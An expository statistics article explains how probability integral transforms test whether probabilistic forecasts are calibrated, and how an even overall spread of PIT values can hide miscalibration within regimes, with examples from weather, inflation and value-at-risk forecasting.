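# Testing whether probabilistic forecasts stay calibrated over time with probability integral transforms

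## Forecast distributions and the probability integral transform

A probabilistic forecast describes an unknown quantity with a probability distribution instead of a single number. A point forecast for tomorrow's noon temperature might be 20 °C. The corresponding forecast distribution, which the forecaster issues before the outcome is known, might be a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 18 °C and 22 °C. Forecasters issue such distributions for wind speed, rainfall, inflation and the value of investment portfolios (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*). The extra detail matters when a decision depends on unlikely outcomes. A shop deciding how much stock to hold needs to know the chance of selling fifteen units as well as the average number sold,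 and *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting* argues for that reason that point forecasts alone are not enough for inventory control.

A forecast distribution is harder to check than a point forecast, because each distribution is matched with only one outcome and nobody observes the true distribution, even afterwards. The true distribution may also change from one period to the next, as Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) point out in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*. However, one can collect many forecasts and check whether they are calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as the distributions imply. In the formulation of Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, the outcome should fall below the forecast's 10% quantile about 10% of the time, below its 50% quantile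 about half the time, and likewise at every other level. Forecasts can be calibrated over ten years as a whole but miscalibrated for long stretches within them, if the errors of one period offset those of another.

### The PIT value and why it is uniform

Write F_t for the cumulative distribution function of the forecast for time t, so that F_t(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than y. Once the outcome y_t arrives, its probability integral transform, or PIT value, is

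z_t = F_t(y_t).

For the temperature forecast with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, an outcome of 18 °C, one standard deviation below the mean, has a PIT value of 0.159. An outcome of 20.5 °C has a PIT value of 0.599. An outcome of 24 °C has a PIT value of 0.977, because the forecast probability of a warmer outcome was only 2.3%.

If the forecast distribution is the true one, the PIT value is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. To prove this, let Y come from a continuous distribution F and choose any p between 0 and 1. Because F is continuous, it equals p somewhere; let y_p be the largest value at which it does. Then F(Y) ≤ p exactly when Y ≤ y_p, and so

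Pr(F(Y) ≤ p) = Pr(Y ≤ y_p) = F(y_p) = p.

A quantity that falls below p with probability p, whatever p may be, has the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1.

The proof does not depend on the shape of F, so PIT values from different forecast distributions are on the same scale and can be pooled, even if a forecaster issues a wide distribution in January and a narrow, lopsided one in July. An ideal forecast, one equal to the true distribution of the outcome given all the information available at the time, produces uniform PIT values at every step. The pooled sample should then show overall uniformity, an even spread from 0 to 1 without regard to time. If the forecaster issues F but the outcome follows another distribution G, the last line of the proof becomes Pr(z ≤ p) = G(y_p), which generally differs from p. Calibration checks test for this difference.

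The transform is older than its use on forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues trace it back at least to Pearson in 1933, although most papers cite Rosenblatt's *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (1952), which showed how to turn several dependent variables into independent uniform ones by transforming each variable given those before it. Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) suggested uniformity as a criterion for forecasts. Dawid's "prequential principle" holds that a judge of forecasts should look only at the pairs of forecast and outcome, whatever model or expert produced the forecasts. According to Gneiting and Resin's *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), Diebold and colleagues then popularised the criterion and proposed checking it with histograms of PIT values.

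### Reading a PIT histogram

The histogram shows how many PIT values fall in each of several equal-width bands between 0 and 1. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bands generally adequate. Calibrated forecasts give a flat histogram, apart from chance variation.

Suppose the forecaster gets the centre right but makes the distribution too narrow, with a standard deviation of 1 °C instead of 2 °C. The outcome of 24 °C then has a PIT value of 0.99997. Over many forecasts, PIT values pile up near 0 and 1, and the histogram is U-shaped. If the distribution is too wide, with a standard deviation of 4 °C, the same outcome has a PIT value of only 0.841. PIT values then cluster near the middle, and the histogram has a hump. Both are dispersion errors. A bias in the centre gives a sloped histogram. If the forecasts run too low, outcomes tend to fall in the upper part of the forecast distributions,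 and the bars rise from left to right.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, simulated dispersion errors with 10,000 normal outcomes whose standard deviation, given what the forecaster knew, was 1. Forecast standard deviations of 3/4, 1 and 5/4 gave U-shaped, flat and hump-shaped histograms, respectively. The formula Pr(z ≤ p) = G(y_p), where G is the true distribution function and y_p is the forecast's p-quantile, gives the size of the effect at both ends of the histogram. It also works for biased forecasts.

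| Normal forecast | Share of PIT values below 0.1 | Share above 0.9 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | flat |
| Standard deviation 3/4 of the true one | 17% | 17% | U |
| Standard deviation 5/4 of the true one | 5% | 5% | hump |
| Mean too low by half a standard deviation | 4% | 22% | rising slope |

The variance of the PIT values summarizes the dispersion error in one number. The uniform distribution on [0, 1] has variance 1/12. Gneiting and Ranjan call a forecast underdispersed (too narrow) when the PIT variance is larger than this and overdispersed (too wide) when it is smaller. A variance of 1/12 does not guarantee a flat histogram, because other shapes can have the same variance.

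A histogram can combine these patterns. Diebold and colleagues simulated a series resembling daily asset returns, with more very small and very large movements than a normal distribution would produce, and issued the same standard normal forecast for each of 4,000 periods. The histogram therefore rose in the middle and at both ends. A U shape usually indicates that the forecast distributions are too narrow, but a forecaster whose bias changes direction from time to time can also produce one.

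Chance also makes the bars uneven. With 4,000 independent PIT values and 20 bands, a calibrated forecaster averages 200 values per band with a standard deviation of about 14, so any one bar should fall between roughly 173 and 227 in 95% of samples. Diebold and colleagues draw such limits for each band on their histograms. Chance puts one of the 20 bars outside its limits on average, so a single bar outside them is not evidence of a fault.

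### Counts and ensembles

The proof of uniformity requires a continuous distribution, but many outcomes are discrete. Suppose a shop forecasts its sales of one item with the Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts, with a mean of 2. The forecast probability is 0.135 of selling nothing, 0.406 of selling at most one unit, and 0.677 of selling at most two. F(Y) can take only these values and some higher ones, so its histogram has gaps even if the forecast is perfect.

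The randomised PIT fills the gaps. If the shop sells two units, the checker draws the PIT value at random, uniformly between 0.406 and 0.677. In general,

z = F(y−) + V · (F(y) − F(y−)),

where F(y−) is the forecast probability of an outcome strictly below y, and V is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. Each possible count owns an interval whose length equals its forecast probability. If the forecast is right, the outcome lands in each interval with that same probability, and the random draw spreads it evenly inside, so the result is exactly uniform. For continuous forecasts the two terms F(y) and F(y−) coincide and the formula returns the ordinary PIT value. One drawback is that two checkers with the same data obtain slightly different histograms. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed a version without the random draw, in which each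 outcome spreads its weight evenly over its whole interval.

Many weather forecasts come as ensembles. An ensemble is a set of typically 20 to 50 runs of a weather model from slightly different starting conditions, which gives a sample rather than a distribution function. The checker records the outcome's rank among the sorted members. With 20 members there are 21 possible ranks, all equally likely if the outcome behaves like one more member of the ensemble. The histogram of ranks can be read like a PIT histogram. If it is U-shaped, the outcome lies outside the whole ensemble more often than the expected 2 times in 21. According to Arnold and colleagues, the rank in an ensemble of m members equals 1 plus the whole-number part of m·z, where z is the randomised PIT value under the distribution that gives each member probability 1/m.

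### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast can be calibrated without being very useful. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 periods in which the outcome followed a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean drawn each period from a standard normal distribution. The ideal forecaster knew the current mean and issued the true distribution. A second, "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run record and issued a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every time. Both forecasters' PIT histograms were essentially flat. The ideal forecaster's central 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% of the time and had an average width of 3.29, compared with 90.7% and 4.65 for the climatological forecaster.

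The forecasters differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated their forecast distributions are. Sharpness depends on the forecasts alone, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration, since a narrow distribution that keeps missing the outcome is worse than a wide one that does not. Some scores, such as the continuous ranked probability score, reward both. This score measures the squared distance between the forecast's distribution function and a step function at the outcome, and lower is better. The ideal forecaster averaged 0.56 and the climatological forecaster 0.78. Tests on PIT values assess only calibration, and a climatological forecaster should pass any test of overall uniformity.

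### Testing for uniformity

A statistical test helps assess how much unevenness chance can explain. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the forecasts are calibrated. In the simplest tests, it also includes the assumption that the PIT values are independent of one another. The tester condenses the PIT values into one number, the test statistic, and works out its null distribution, which is the distribution it would have if the null hypothesis were true. The p-value is the probability, under the null distribution, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. A test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

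The size of a test is the rate at which it rejects calibrated forecasts, and it should match the chosen significance level. Its power is the rate at which it rejects miscalibrated forecasts, and it depends on the kind and severity of the miscalibration and on the number of forecasts.

Pearson's chi-squared test works directly on the histogram. With O_i values in band i and an expected count E, the number of forecasts divided by the number of bands, the statistic is the sum over all bands of (O_i − E)²/E. Suppose that 200 forecasts give these counts:

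| PIT band | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed count | 52 | 35 | 30 | 33 | 50 |
| Expected count | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| (O − E)²/E | 3.600 | 0.625 | 2.500 | 1.225 | 2.500 |

The statistic is 10.45. Its null distribution is approximately chi-squared with 4 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bands because the counts must add up to 200. Under the null, a value at least this large has probability 0.033, so the test rejects at the 5% level. With the same proportions in a sample of 400, the statistic doubles to 20.9 and the p-value drops to about 0.0003.

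The power of this five-band test also grows with the sample size. If the forecast standard deviation is three quarters of the true one, the test rejects calibration in about 27% of samples of 50 forecasts and about 86% of samples of 200. Failure to reject in a short sample is therefore weak evidence of calibration.

The tester also has to choose the number of bands. Flanagan, Kasha and colleagues (2026), in *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts*, used 1,000 bands for about 16,000 forecasts, which gives an expected count of 16 per band and 999 degrees of freedom. Narrow bands can reveal faults confined to a small part of the scale, such as the extreme tails, but they also add noise. Under the null hypothesis, the chi-squared statistic here has a mean of 999 and a standard deviation of about 45, and this variation can hide a mild, smooth departure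 from uniformity.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not require grouping PIT values into bands. For every p it compares the share of values at or below p with p itself, and the statistic is the largest gap. For large samples of n values the 5% threshold is about 1.36/√n, which is 0.096 for 200 forecasts. If the values in the table lie evenly within their bands, the largest gap is 0.06, at p = 0.2, and the test does not reject (p-value about 0.47). The gap stays small because the shortage of middle values offsets the surplus of low values before the surplus of high values is counted. With counts that rise across the bands (30, 30, 40, 50 and 50), the chi-squared statistic is 10.0, almost the same as before, but the largest gap is 0.10 and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects. The test is more sensitive to bias than to dispersion errors of similar size.

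Rosenblatt had already proposed both tests for transformed data in 1952. Diebold and colleagues doubted that such tests would be of much practical use by themselves, because a rejection does not show what is wrong. For example, the five counts above give a chi-squared statistic of 10.45 in any order, including orders that look nothing like a U, so the tester has to look at the histogram to diagnose the problem. Dependence between successive PIT values can also push either statistic past its threshold, so a rejection may not come from the shape of the histogram.

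## How an even overall spread can hide miscalibrated periods

The results of the chi-squared and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests don't depend on the order of the PIT values. The tests therefore can't distinguish ten years of calibrated forecasts from five years of forecasts that were too wide followed by five years that were too narrow, if the two faults offset each other.

Let G_t be the true distribution of the outcome at time t, given the information available when the forecaster issues F_t, and write F_t⁻¹(p) for the forecast's p-quantile. The formula Pr(z ≤ p) = G(y_p) then gives the distribution function of the PIT value at time t,

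Π_t(p) = G_t(F_t⁻¹(p)),

which equals p for every p if the forecast is ideal. Overall uniformity asks for less. Under the definition of Gneiting and colleagues, a sequence of forecasts is calibrated if

(1/T) · [Π_1(p) + … + Π_T(p)] → p for every p between 0 and 1

as the number of forecasts T grows. They prove that the share of PIT values at or below p converges to p exactly when this condition holds, provided that outcomes far apart in time are nearly independent. A flat histogram is therefore evidence about a time average.

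Anyone who relies on today's forecast needs Π_t(p) = p today. To reach that conclusion from a flat histogram, one would have to argue as follows:

1. The PIT values of the whole sample spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Therefore the average of Π_t(p) over the sample is close to p.
3. Therefore Π_t(p) is close to p in every period of the sample.
4. Today resembles some period of the sample, so Π_t(p) is close to p today.

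When the sample is long, the theorem justifies using the histogram to judge whether forecasts are calibrated on average, but forecasts can be calibrated on average without being calibrated in each period. For example, outcomes may fall below the forecast's 5% quantile 8% of the time in one half of the sample and 2% in the other, which still averages 5%.

The shorter a period is, the more miscalibrated it can be without affecting the overall spread. If outcomes fall below the p-quantile at the correct rate p over the whole sample, the rate within a period that makes up a fraction w of the sample can be as high as p/w. For the 5% quantile, the rate could be 10% throughout half of the sample, 50% throughout a tenth of it, or 100% throughout a twentieth, provided that outcomes never fall below the quantile elsewhere. In ten years of daily forecasts, a twentieth is six months, which could be the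 length of a crisis.

Gneiting and colleagues also define a stricter condition, under which the average must converge to p along every subsequence of periods. This is equivalent to Π_t(p) itself converging to p, and a histogram of the pooled sample cannot show whether it holds.

### A forecaster who ignores the regime

Suppose that outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in calm periods, and one with mean 0 and variance 4 in volatile periods. Each kind of period takes up half of the time. The forecaster always issues the equal mixture of the two distributions,

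F(x) = ½Φ(x) + ½Φ(x/2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The PIT value is at most p with probability Φ(F⁻¹(p)) in calm periods and Φ(F⁻¹(p)/2) in volatile ones. The average over time is

½Φ(F⁻¹(p)) + ½Φ(F⁻¹(p)/2) = F(F⁻¹(p)) = p,

so the pooled PIT values are exactly uniform.

Within each regime they are far from uniform. The forecast's 5% quantile is about −2.615. Outcomes fall below it about 0.45% of the time in calm periods and 9.55% of the time in volatile ones, close to the 10% ceiling for a period that fills half of the sample. The central 90% interval, from −2.615 to 2.615, contains 99.1% of calm outcomes and 80.9% of volatile ones. The histograms of the two regimes have opposite shapes:

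| PIT band | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm periods | 12.1% | 24.6% | 26.5% | 24.6% | 12.1% |
| Volatile periods | 27.9% | 15.4% | 13.5% | 15.4% | 27.9% |
| Whole sample | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A longer sample does not help. If it contains equal numbers of calm and volatile periods, the five-band chi-squared test at the 5% level rejects about 4.5% of the time, whatever the sample's length. The rate is slightly below 5% because fixing the number of periods of each kind makes the pooled counts vary slightly less than they would for independent uniform values. A count can separate the hump in the calm periods from the U in the volatile ones only if it also divides the sample by time, as the tile test does.

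Sharpness also does little to reveal the problem. The mixture's 90% intervals have an average width of 5.23, only 6% wider than the 4.93 of an ideal forecaster who knew the regime. The climatological forecaster in the earlier simulation was easier to spot because its intervals were about 40% wider than the ideal ones.

The mixture is the best possible forecast if each day's regime is drawn independently and nothing indicates it in advance. Its PIT values are then independent as well as uniform. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) makes the general point that calibrated forecasts of different sharpness differ only in the information they are conditioned on. The mixture becomes a poor forecast when regimes last, because the forecaster has then ignored recent data that show which regime is in force.

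Auto-calibration is strictly stronger than uniformity of the PIT values, but it does not catch this failure either. Gneiting and Resin call a forecast auto-calibrated if the outcomes that follow a given forecast distribution have that distribution. The mixture forecaster meets this condition. Its forecast never changes, so conditioning on it gives no information about the period.

A construction by Gneiting and colleagues shows that forecasters who partly adapt to the regime can also produce a flat histogram. Suppose outcomes are normal with variance 1 in one period and 0.1 in another of equal length. In the first period the forecaster issues an equal mixture of normal distributions with variances 1 and 0.4, and in the second the same shape at half the scale. The forecast variances are 0.7 and 0.175, so the forecasts adapt, but not enough. Outcomes fall below the forecast's 5% quantile 8.5%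 of the time in the first period and 1.5% in the second, yet the pooled PIT values are exactly uniform. The forecasts are also sharper on average than the true distributions, with a mean variance of 0.44 against 0.55. If "calibrated" meant only overall uniformity, maximising sharpness subject to calibration would mean choosing this forecaster over the ideal one.

### A bias that changes sign

Errors in the centre of the forecast can cancel in the same way. Suppose outcomes have variance 1 and a mean of +0.5 in the first half of a year and −0.5 in the second. The forecaster always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.25, which is the variance of outcomes over the whole year. The forecast's 5% quantile is −1.84. Outcomes fall below it 1.0% of the time in the first half and 9.0% in the second, and these rates are swapped in the upper tail. Over the whole year, the share of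 PIT values at or below p should differ from p by less than 0.003 at every p.

Arnold and colleagues describe a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year of daily forecasts. If the bias changes direction halfway through, the full-year PIT values may look close to uniform, and the forecaster misses the fault. If the forecaster instead notices the bias after six months and tests the model then, an ordinary p-value is not valid because the data determined when to test. Their case study of weather forecasts contains real examples of errors that offset each other across periods.

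The faults need not come in long blocks to cancel out. Gneiting and colleagues analyse the meteorologist Hamill's 2001 example, in which every forecast is wrong. The outcome is normal with variance 1 around a mean that the forecaster knows. Each time, the forecaster picks one of three faulty forecasts at random: a mean too high by 0.5, a mean too low by 0.5, or a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. The two kinds of biased forecast together produce a U-shaped histogram, and the forecasts that are too wide produce a hump. These shapes nearly cancel, so the pooled distribution of PIT values departs from uniformity by at most 0.0032. The 5% Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold is larger than that until the sample exceeds about 180,000 forecasts.

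Splitting Hamill's sample into periods would not expose the faults, because each period would contain the same random mix of them. Tests of calibration over time are useful where errors persist, as they often do in financial markets.

### Trailing windows in volatile markets

Banks and investors commonly measure market risk with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated share of days, such as 1% or 5%. VaR is a quantile of the forecast distribution of returns. Historical simulation, a popular way to build that distribution, gives equal probability to each return in a trailing window, such as the last 500 trading days. It treats all the returns in the window as draws from a single distribution, although it appears to assume nothing about that distribution's shape.

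Suppose the window contains 500 calm days with a standard deviation of 1, and the standard deviation then doubles. After 100 days, a fifth of the window comes from the volatile regime. After 250 days, half does, and the forecast is the equal mixture from the worked example. The table shows how often returns fall below the forecast's 5% quantile as days from the new regime fill the window, after volatility doubles and after it returns to the calm level. The figures exclude sampling error within the window.

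| Trading days since the change | Volatility has doubled | Volatility has halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 15.9% | 0.11% |
| 250 | 9.55% | 0.45% |
| 500 | 5% | 5% |

If calm and volatile periods alternate every 500 days, returns fall below the forecast's 5% quantile on about 10.8% of volatile days and 1.1% of calm ones. Over the whole sample, the rate is about 6%, which looks like a small error.

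Real returns show the same pattern. Zumbach (2020), in *Tile test for back-testing risk evaluation*, compared two methods on about twenty years of daily returns of the Swiss bank UBS. One took its forecast distribution from the returns in a trailing window of about two years. The other estimated current volatility from past squared returns, with weights that declined smoothly with age, and used the trailing window only for the shape of the distribution. When Zumbach plotted the PIT values against time, those from the simple window formed clusters, and the method misjudged risk in the same direction, sometimes for years, even though its PIT values could still be uniform over the whole sample. The second method's values looked evenly scattered throughout.

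Equal weighting causes another error. A large return enters the window with weight 1/500, keeps that weight for 500 days and then drops out overnight. The estimated volatility can then fall suddenly on a day when nothing unusual happened in the market. Zumbach calls this an "echo".

Such a window does harm because volatile days cluster, so the last two weeks tend to be a better guide to tomorrow than the last two years. Cont (2005), in *Volatility Clustering in Financial Markets*, quotes Mandelbrot's observation that "large changes tend to be followed by large changes, of either sign". The direction of returns is close to unpredictable, with little correlation between successive returns beyond about twenty minutes, but their absolute size is positively correlated over several weeks, and this correlation declines slowly. The GARCH model, a standard statistical description of clustering, makes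 today's variance depend on yesterday's variance and the size of yesterday's surprise.

GARCH reproduces clustering without explaining it. Cont reviews several proposed economic mechanisms:

- News reaches the market in many streams, some of which persist much longer than others, and their sum has a long memory.
- Traders switch between strategies. In a model by Lux and Marchesi, some traders bet that prices will return to fundamental value and others follow trends. Volatility breaks out when the share of trend-followers passes a threshold, and then subsides.
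- Investors are slow to act, so the market alternates between quiet and active regimes, some of which last very long.

The evidence for clustering is much stronger than the evidence for any one of these explanations. Cont describes the slow decline in the correlation of absolute returns as stable across asset types and time periods.

Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, shows how little a trailing window can respond to a change in risk. With 250 equally weighted returns, the 1% VaR is the third-worst return in the window. The stock market crash of 19 October 1987 became the worst return and pushed the previous second-worst into third place. That return was almost equal to the one it replaced, so the VaR estimate for a portfolio holding the S&P 500 hardly moved the day after the crash. The 5% VaR also lagged. The portfolio's losses exceeded it on 7 of the 21 trading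 days that October, compared with about one expected.

The method also responds only to losses. Pritsker proves that the VaR estimate cannot rise after a day on which the portfolio made money or lost less than the current VaR. An investor who had bet on falling prices made a large profit on the day of the crash, but the estimated risk of that position did not change. In a GARCH model with average volatility, the true VaR should rise on about 32% of days, but the 1% VaR estimate rises on only about 1%.

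Pritsker measured the resulting errors by simulating 200 years of daily exchange rates from GARCH models fitted to real data, so that the true VaR was known. Losses exceeded the estimated 1% VaR on about 1.5% of days, which suggests the method is fairly good. But within one two-year stretch of the simulated pound–dollar rate, the estimate understated the true risk by 40% to 100% for about fifty consecutive trading days. Errors fifty days apart had a correlation of about 0.5.

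Banks' own risk measures have also had offsetting errors, over longer periods. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, studied the VaR figures of several large US banks before, during and after the financial crisis. The figures were too conservative before and after the crisis, but during it losses exceeded them too often and in clusters. In a count over all three periods, the shortage of exceedances in the quiet years would offset the surplus in the crisis. In an earlier version of the work, *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014), GARCH-based measures estimated from the same banks' trading revenues were the most accurate in the crisis and showed no clustering. This suggests that slow adaptation was a large part of the banks' problem.

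### Measuring the hidden part

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much a flat histogram hides overall, which the tail rates at a single quantile do not show. If the true distribution has density g and the forecast has density f, the divergence is the average of log g(Y) − log f(Y) over outcomes Y drawn from the true distribution. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. A common score for forecasts is the log score, the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, so the divergence is also the average amount by which the forecaster's log score falls short of an ideal forecaster's.

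Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, use the fact that the PIT values carry the whole of this divergence. Differentiating Π_t gives the density of the PIT value at time t,

π_t(u) = g_t(y)/f_t(y), where y = F_t⁻¹(u).

At the realised outcome, this means that log π_t(z_t) = log g_t(y_t) − log f_t(y_t). Averaging both sides over the possible outcomes gives

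D(G_t ‖ F_t) = D(Π_t ‖ U),

where D is the divergence and U is the uniform distribution. The distance of the forecast from the truth equals the distance of the PIT distribution from uniform.

One can now split the average divergence over a sample into the part that appears in the pooled histogram and the part that does not. Let π̄ be the average of the densities π_t over the T periods, which is the density of the pooled PIT values, and let Π̄ be the corresponding distribution. For each period,

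log π_t = log(π_t/π̄) + log π̄.

Multiply by π_t, integrate from 0 to 1 and average over time. The first term on the right becomes the average divergence of each period from the pool. In the second, log π̄ is the same in every period, so averaging π_t turns it into the integral of π̄ log π̄, which is the divergence of the pool from uniform. The result is

average of D(G_t ‖ F_t) = D(Π̄ ‖ U) + average of D(Π_t ‖ Π̄).

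The pooled histogram can reveal only the first term on the right. In the two-regime example that term is zero and the second is 0.093, using natural logarithms. Over 100 periods the shortfall adds up to about 9.3, so an ideal forecaster would typically have given the observed outcomes a joint density about 10,000 times higher than the mixture forecaster did. The divergence is 0.114 in calm periods and 0.071 in volatile ones, so by this measure the unnecessarily wide forecasts of calm periods are the larger error, although a bank would worry more about the volatile periods. In the example where the bias changes sign, the second term is about 0.11.

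### Correcting forecasts over time

A forecaster who finds miscalibration can recalibrate by replacing the forecast F_t(y) with τ(F_t(y)), where τ is an increasing function from the unit interval to itself. For example, if past outcomes fell below the forecast's 5% quantile 8% of the time, τ maps 0.05 to 0.08.

Forecasters usually estimate one such function from past PIT values and keep using it. The best fixed choice is τ = Π̄, which makes the pooled PIT values uniform and so removes the first term of the decomposition. The second term does not change, because a fixed function transforms the PIT values of every period in the same way, and applying the same transformation to two distributions leaves the divergence between them unchanged.

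Suppose the forecaster in the two-regime example issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.5, the correct variance for the two regimes combined. The average divergence is 0.112, of which 0.019 shows in the pooled histogram. The best fixed correction turns the normal forecast into the equal mixture of the two regimes, which removes that 0.019 but leaves the other 83% of the average divergence.

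Wu and Griffin let the function change over time. The ideal choice at time t is Π_t, which is unknown, so they estimate it in two ways. Their "score-driven" method adjusts the parameters of τ after each outcome, in the direction that would have most improved the latest forecast's log score. It runs five versions in parallel, from one that never changes to one that adapts quickly, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. The second method adds a small neural network that sets part of the correction before the outcome arrives, based on the shape of the current forecast distribution, such as its width and asymmetry. Either method can use a two-parameter beta curve or a more flexible spline, a curve made of joined pieces.

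They tested the methods on simulated forecasts that combined the distributions of 20 forecasters. In one scenario, the forecasters' disagreement switched between very small and very large, in spells that typically lasted 100 periods or more. The distortions of the two regimes largely cancelled, and the pooled histogram was close to flat, although the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test still rejected uniformity in all ten simulated samples. The gains in log score per period over the uncorrected forecasts were:

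| Correction | Beta curve | Spline |
|---|---|---|
| One function, refitted every 50 periods to all past PIT values | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Score-driven | 0.116 | 0.113 |
| Score-driven, with the neural network | 0.143 | 0.134 |

The score-driven method can respond only after the PIT values change. After a switch to strong disagreement, its gains stayed near zero for at least 30 periods, while the gains of the version with the network jumped to about 0.2 in the first period. The network works only if the change in regime also changes the shape of the forecast distribution, as it did here, so it would not help the forecaster who always issues the same mixture.

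Adapting over time hurts when the fault is constant. When forecasts were consistently biased or consistently too narrow, the score-driven method scored 0.015 to 0.021 per period worse than the single function because it kept reacting to chance variation. Wu and Griffin's results for US inflation from 1961 to 2014 look similar. The combined forecasts tended to be too high throughout, and the single beta curve improved the log score most, by 0.032 per quarter against 0.026 for the score-driven version.

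The results for nine exchange rates depended on how the forecasts had been combined. One method gave forecasts that were already close to calibrated, and recalibration did not significantly improve their log score. A second method gave forecasts that were too wide, apparently more so in the early years, and the adaptive beta corrections raised the log score by up to 0.05 per month for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen.

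Adaptive correction can also make PIT values depend on one another, a fault that a histogram does not show, because each new correction depends on past PIT values. In another simulated scenario, Wu and Griffin applied a standard test of independence under 12 settings of the combination method. The uncorrected PIT values passed under an average of 7.1 settings, and those corrected with adaptive beta curves passed under none.

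## Independence of successive PIT values and the tests for it

Ideal one-step-ahead forecasts produce PIT values that are independent and uniform. If earlier PIT values help predict the next one, the forecaster has not used all the available information, even if the histogram of the whole sample is flat. Several standard tests check for this dependence.

### Why ideal forecasts give independent PIT values

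Let A_t be the information behind the forecast F_t, and suppose that it includes all earlier forecasts and outcomes. For an ideal forecast,

Pr(Y_t ≤ y | A_t) = F_t(y) for every y.

Given A_t, F_t is a fixed distribution function, so the earlier proof of uniformity applies to it unchanged:

Pr(z_t ≤ p | A_t) = p.

The right-hand side is the same whatever A_t contains, so z_t is independent of A_t. The earlier PIT values depend only on earlier forecasts and outcomes, which belong to A_t, so z_t is independent of them too. Applying this to z_T, then to z_{T−1}, and so on back to z_1 gives

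Pr(z_1 ≤ p_1, …, z_T ≤ p_T) = p_1 · p_2 · … · p_T.

Diebold and colleagues proved this for forecasters who use only the past outcomes of the series. Strähl and Ziegel (2017), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, extended the result to forecasters who also use outside information, such as the expert judgement used in the Bank of England's inflation forecasts. Mitchell and Wallis (2011) call uniformity and independence together "complete calibration". Tsyplakov (2015), in *Theoretical Guidelines for a Partially Informed Forecast Examiner*, considers that term too generous, for reasons given at the end of this section.

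The proof requires the forecaster's information A_t to include the earlier outcomes. For the forecaster who ignores the regime and always issues the same mixture, A_t omits them, so z_t need not be independent of them. More generally, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) note in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that if each forecast is auto-calibrated on its own, the PIT values are uniform but may still depend on one another.

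Independence alone is not enough either, since forecasts that are always too narrow by the same factor can also have independent PIT values.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

PIT values may legitimately be dependent when the forecast horizon h is longer than one step. Suppose that a price changes each day by an independent standard normal amount e_t, and that a forecaster predicts its level two days ahead. The ideal forecast for day t is normal, with mean y_{t−2} and variance 2, so

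z_t = Φ((e_{t−1} + e_t)/√2).

The previous PIT value, z_{t−1}, depends on e_{t−2} + e_{t−1}, so it shares the shock e_{t−1} with z_t, and the correlation between the two values is 0.48. The forecaster could not have avoided this, because z_{t−1} was still unknown when the forecast for day t went out. Values two days apart share no shock and are independent.

A forecaster working h steps ahead issues F_t at time t−h, when the latest known PIT value is z_{t−h}. Arnold and colleagues therefore call forecasts calibrated at lag h if z_t is uniform given z_{t−h} and all earlier PIT values. This definition does not restrict the dependence between values fewer than h steps apart. For h = 1, it requires the PIT values to be uniform and independent.

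One way to deal with the permitted dependence, suggested by Diebold and colleagues, is to split the PIT values into h series, each containing every h-th value. For two-step forecasts, one series contains z_1, z_3, z_5 and so on, and the other z_2, z_4, z_6 and so on. If the forecasts are ideal, the values within each series are independent and uniform, although values in the combined series can be dependent. The tester tests each series at level α/h and rejects calibration if any test rejects. The overall rate of false rejections is then at most α.

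Splitting leaves plenty of forecasts in each series when there are thousands of daily returns, but few in macroeconomics. Tsyplakov evaluates 64 one-year-ahead inflation forecasts that Sweden's central bank issued about four times a year. Splitting them would give four series of 16 forecasts, each tested at the 1.25% level. Tsyplakov instead keeps the sample whole and uses standard errors that allow for autocorrelation.

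Data revisions create a related problem. Statistical offices often correct a preliminary figure later, so a forecaster may not know the final value of the last outcome when issuing the next forecast. Tsyplakov argues that independence of the final PIT values can then be irrelevant. The tester should compare each PIT value with PIT values computed from the preliminary figures that the forecaster had.

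### Correlograms

A correlogram is a bar chart of a series' autocorrelations, that is, its correlations with its own past values at lags 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sample autocorrelation of the PIT values at lag j is

r_j = Σ (z_t − z̄)(z_{t−j} − z̄) / Σ (z_t − z̄)²,

where z̄ is the average PIT value. For T independent values, about 95% of the bars should lie within 1.96/√T of zero, which is 0.031 for 4,000 forecasts. At horizon h, the first h−1 bars are uninformative, and the limits for the later ones should be wider. In the two-day example they should be about 21% wider.

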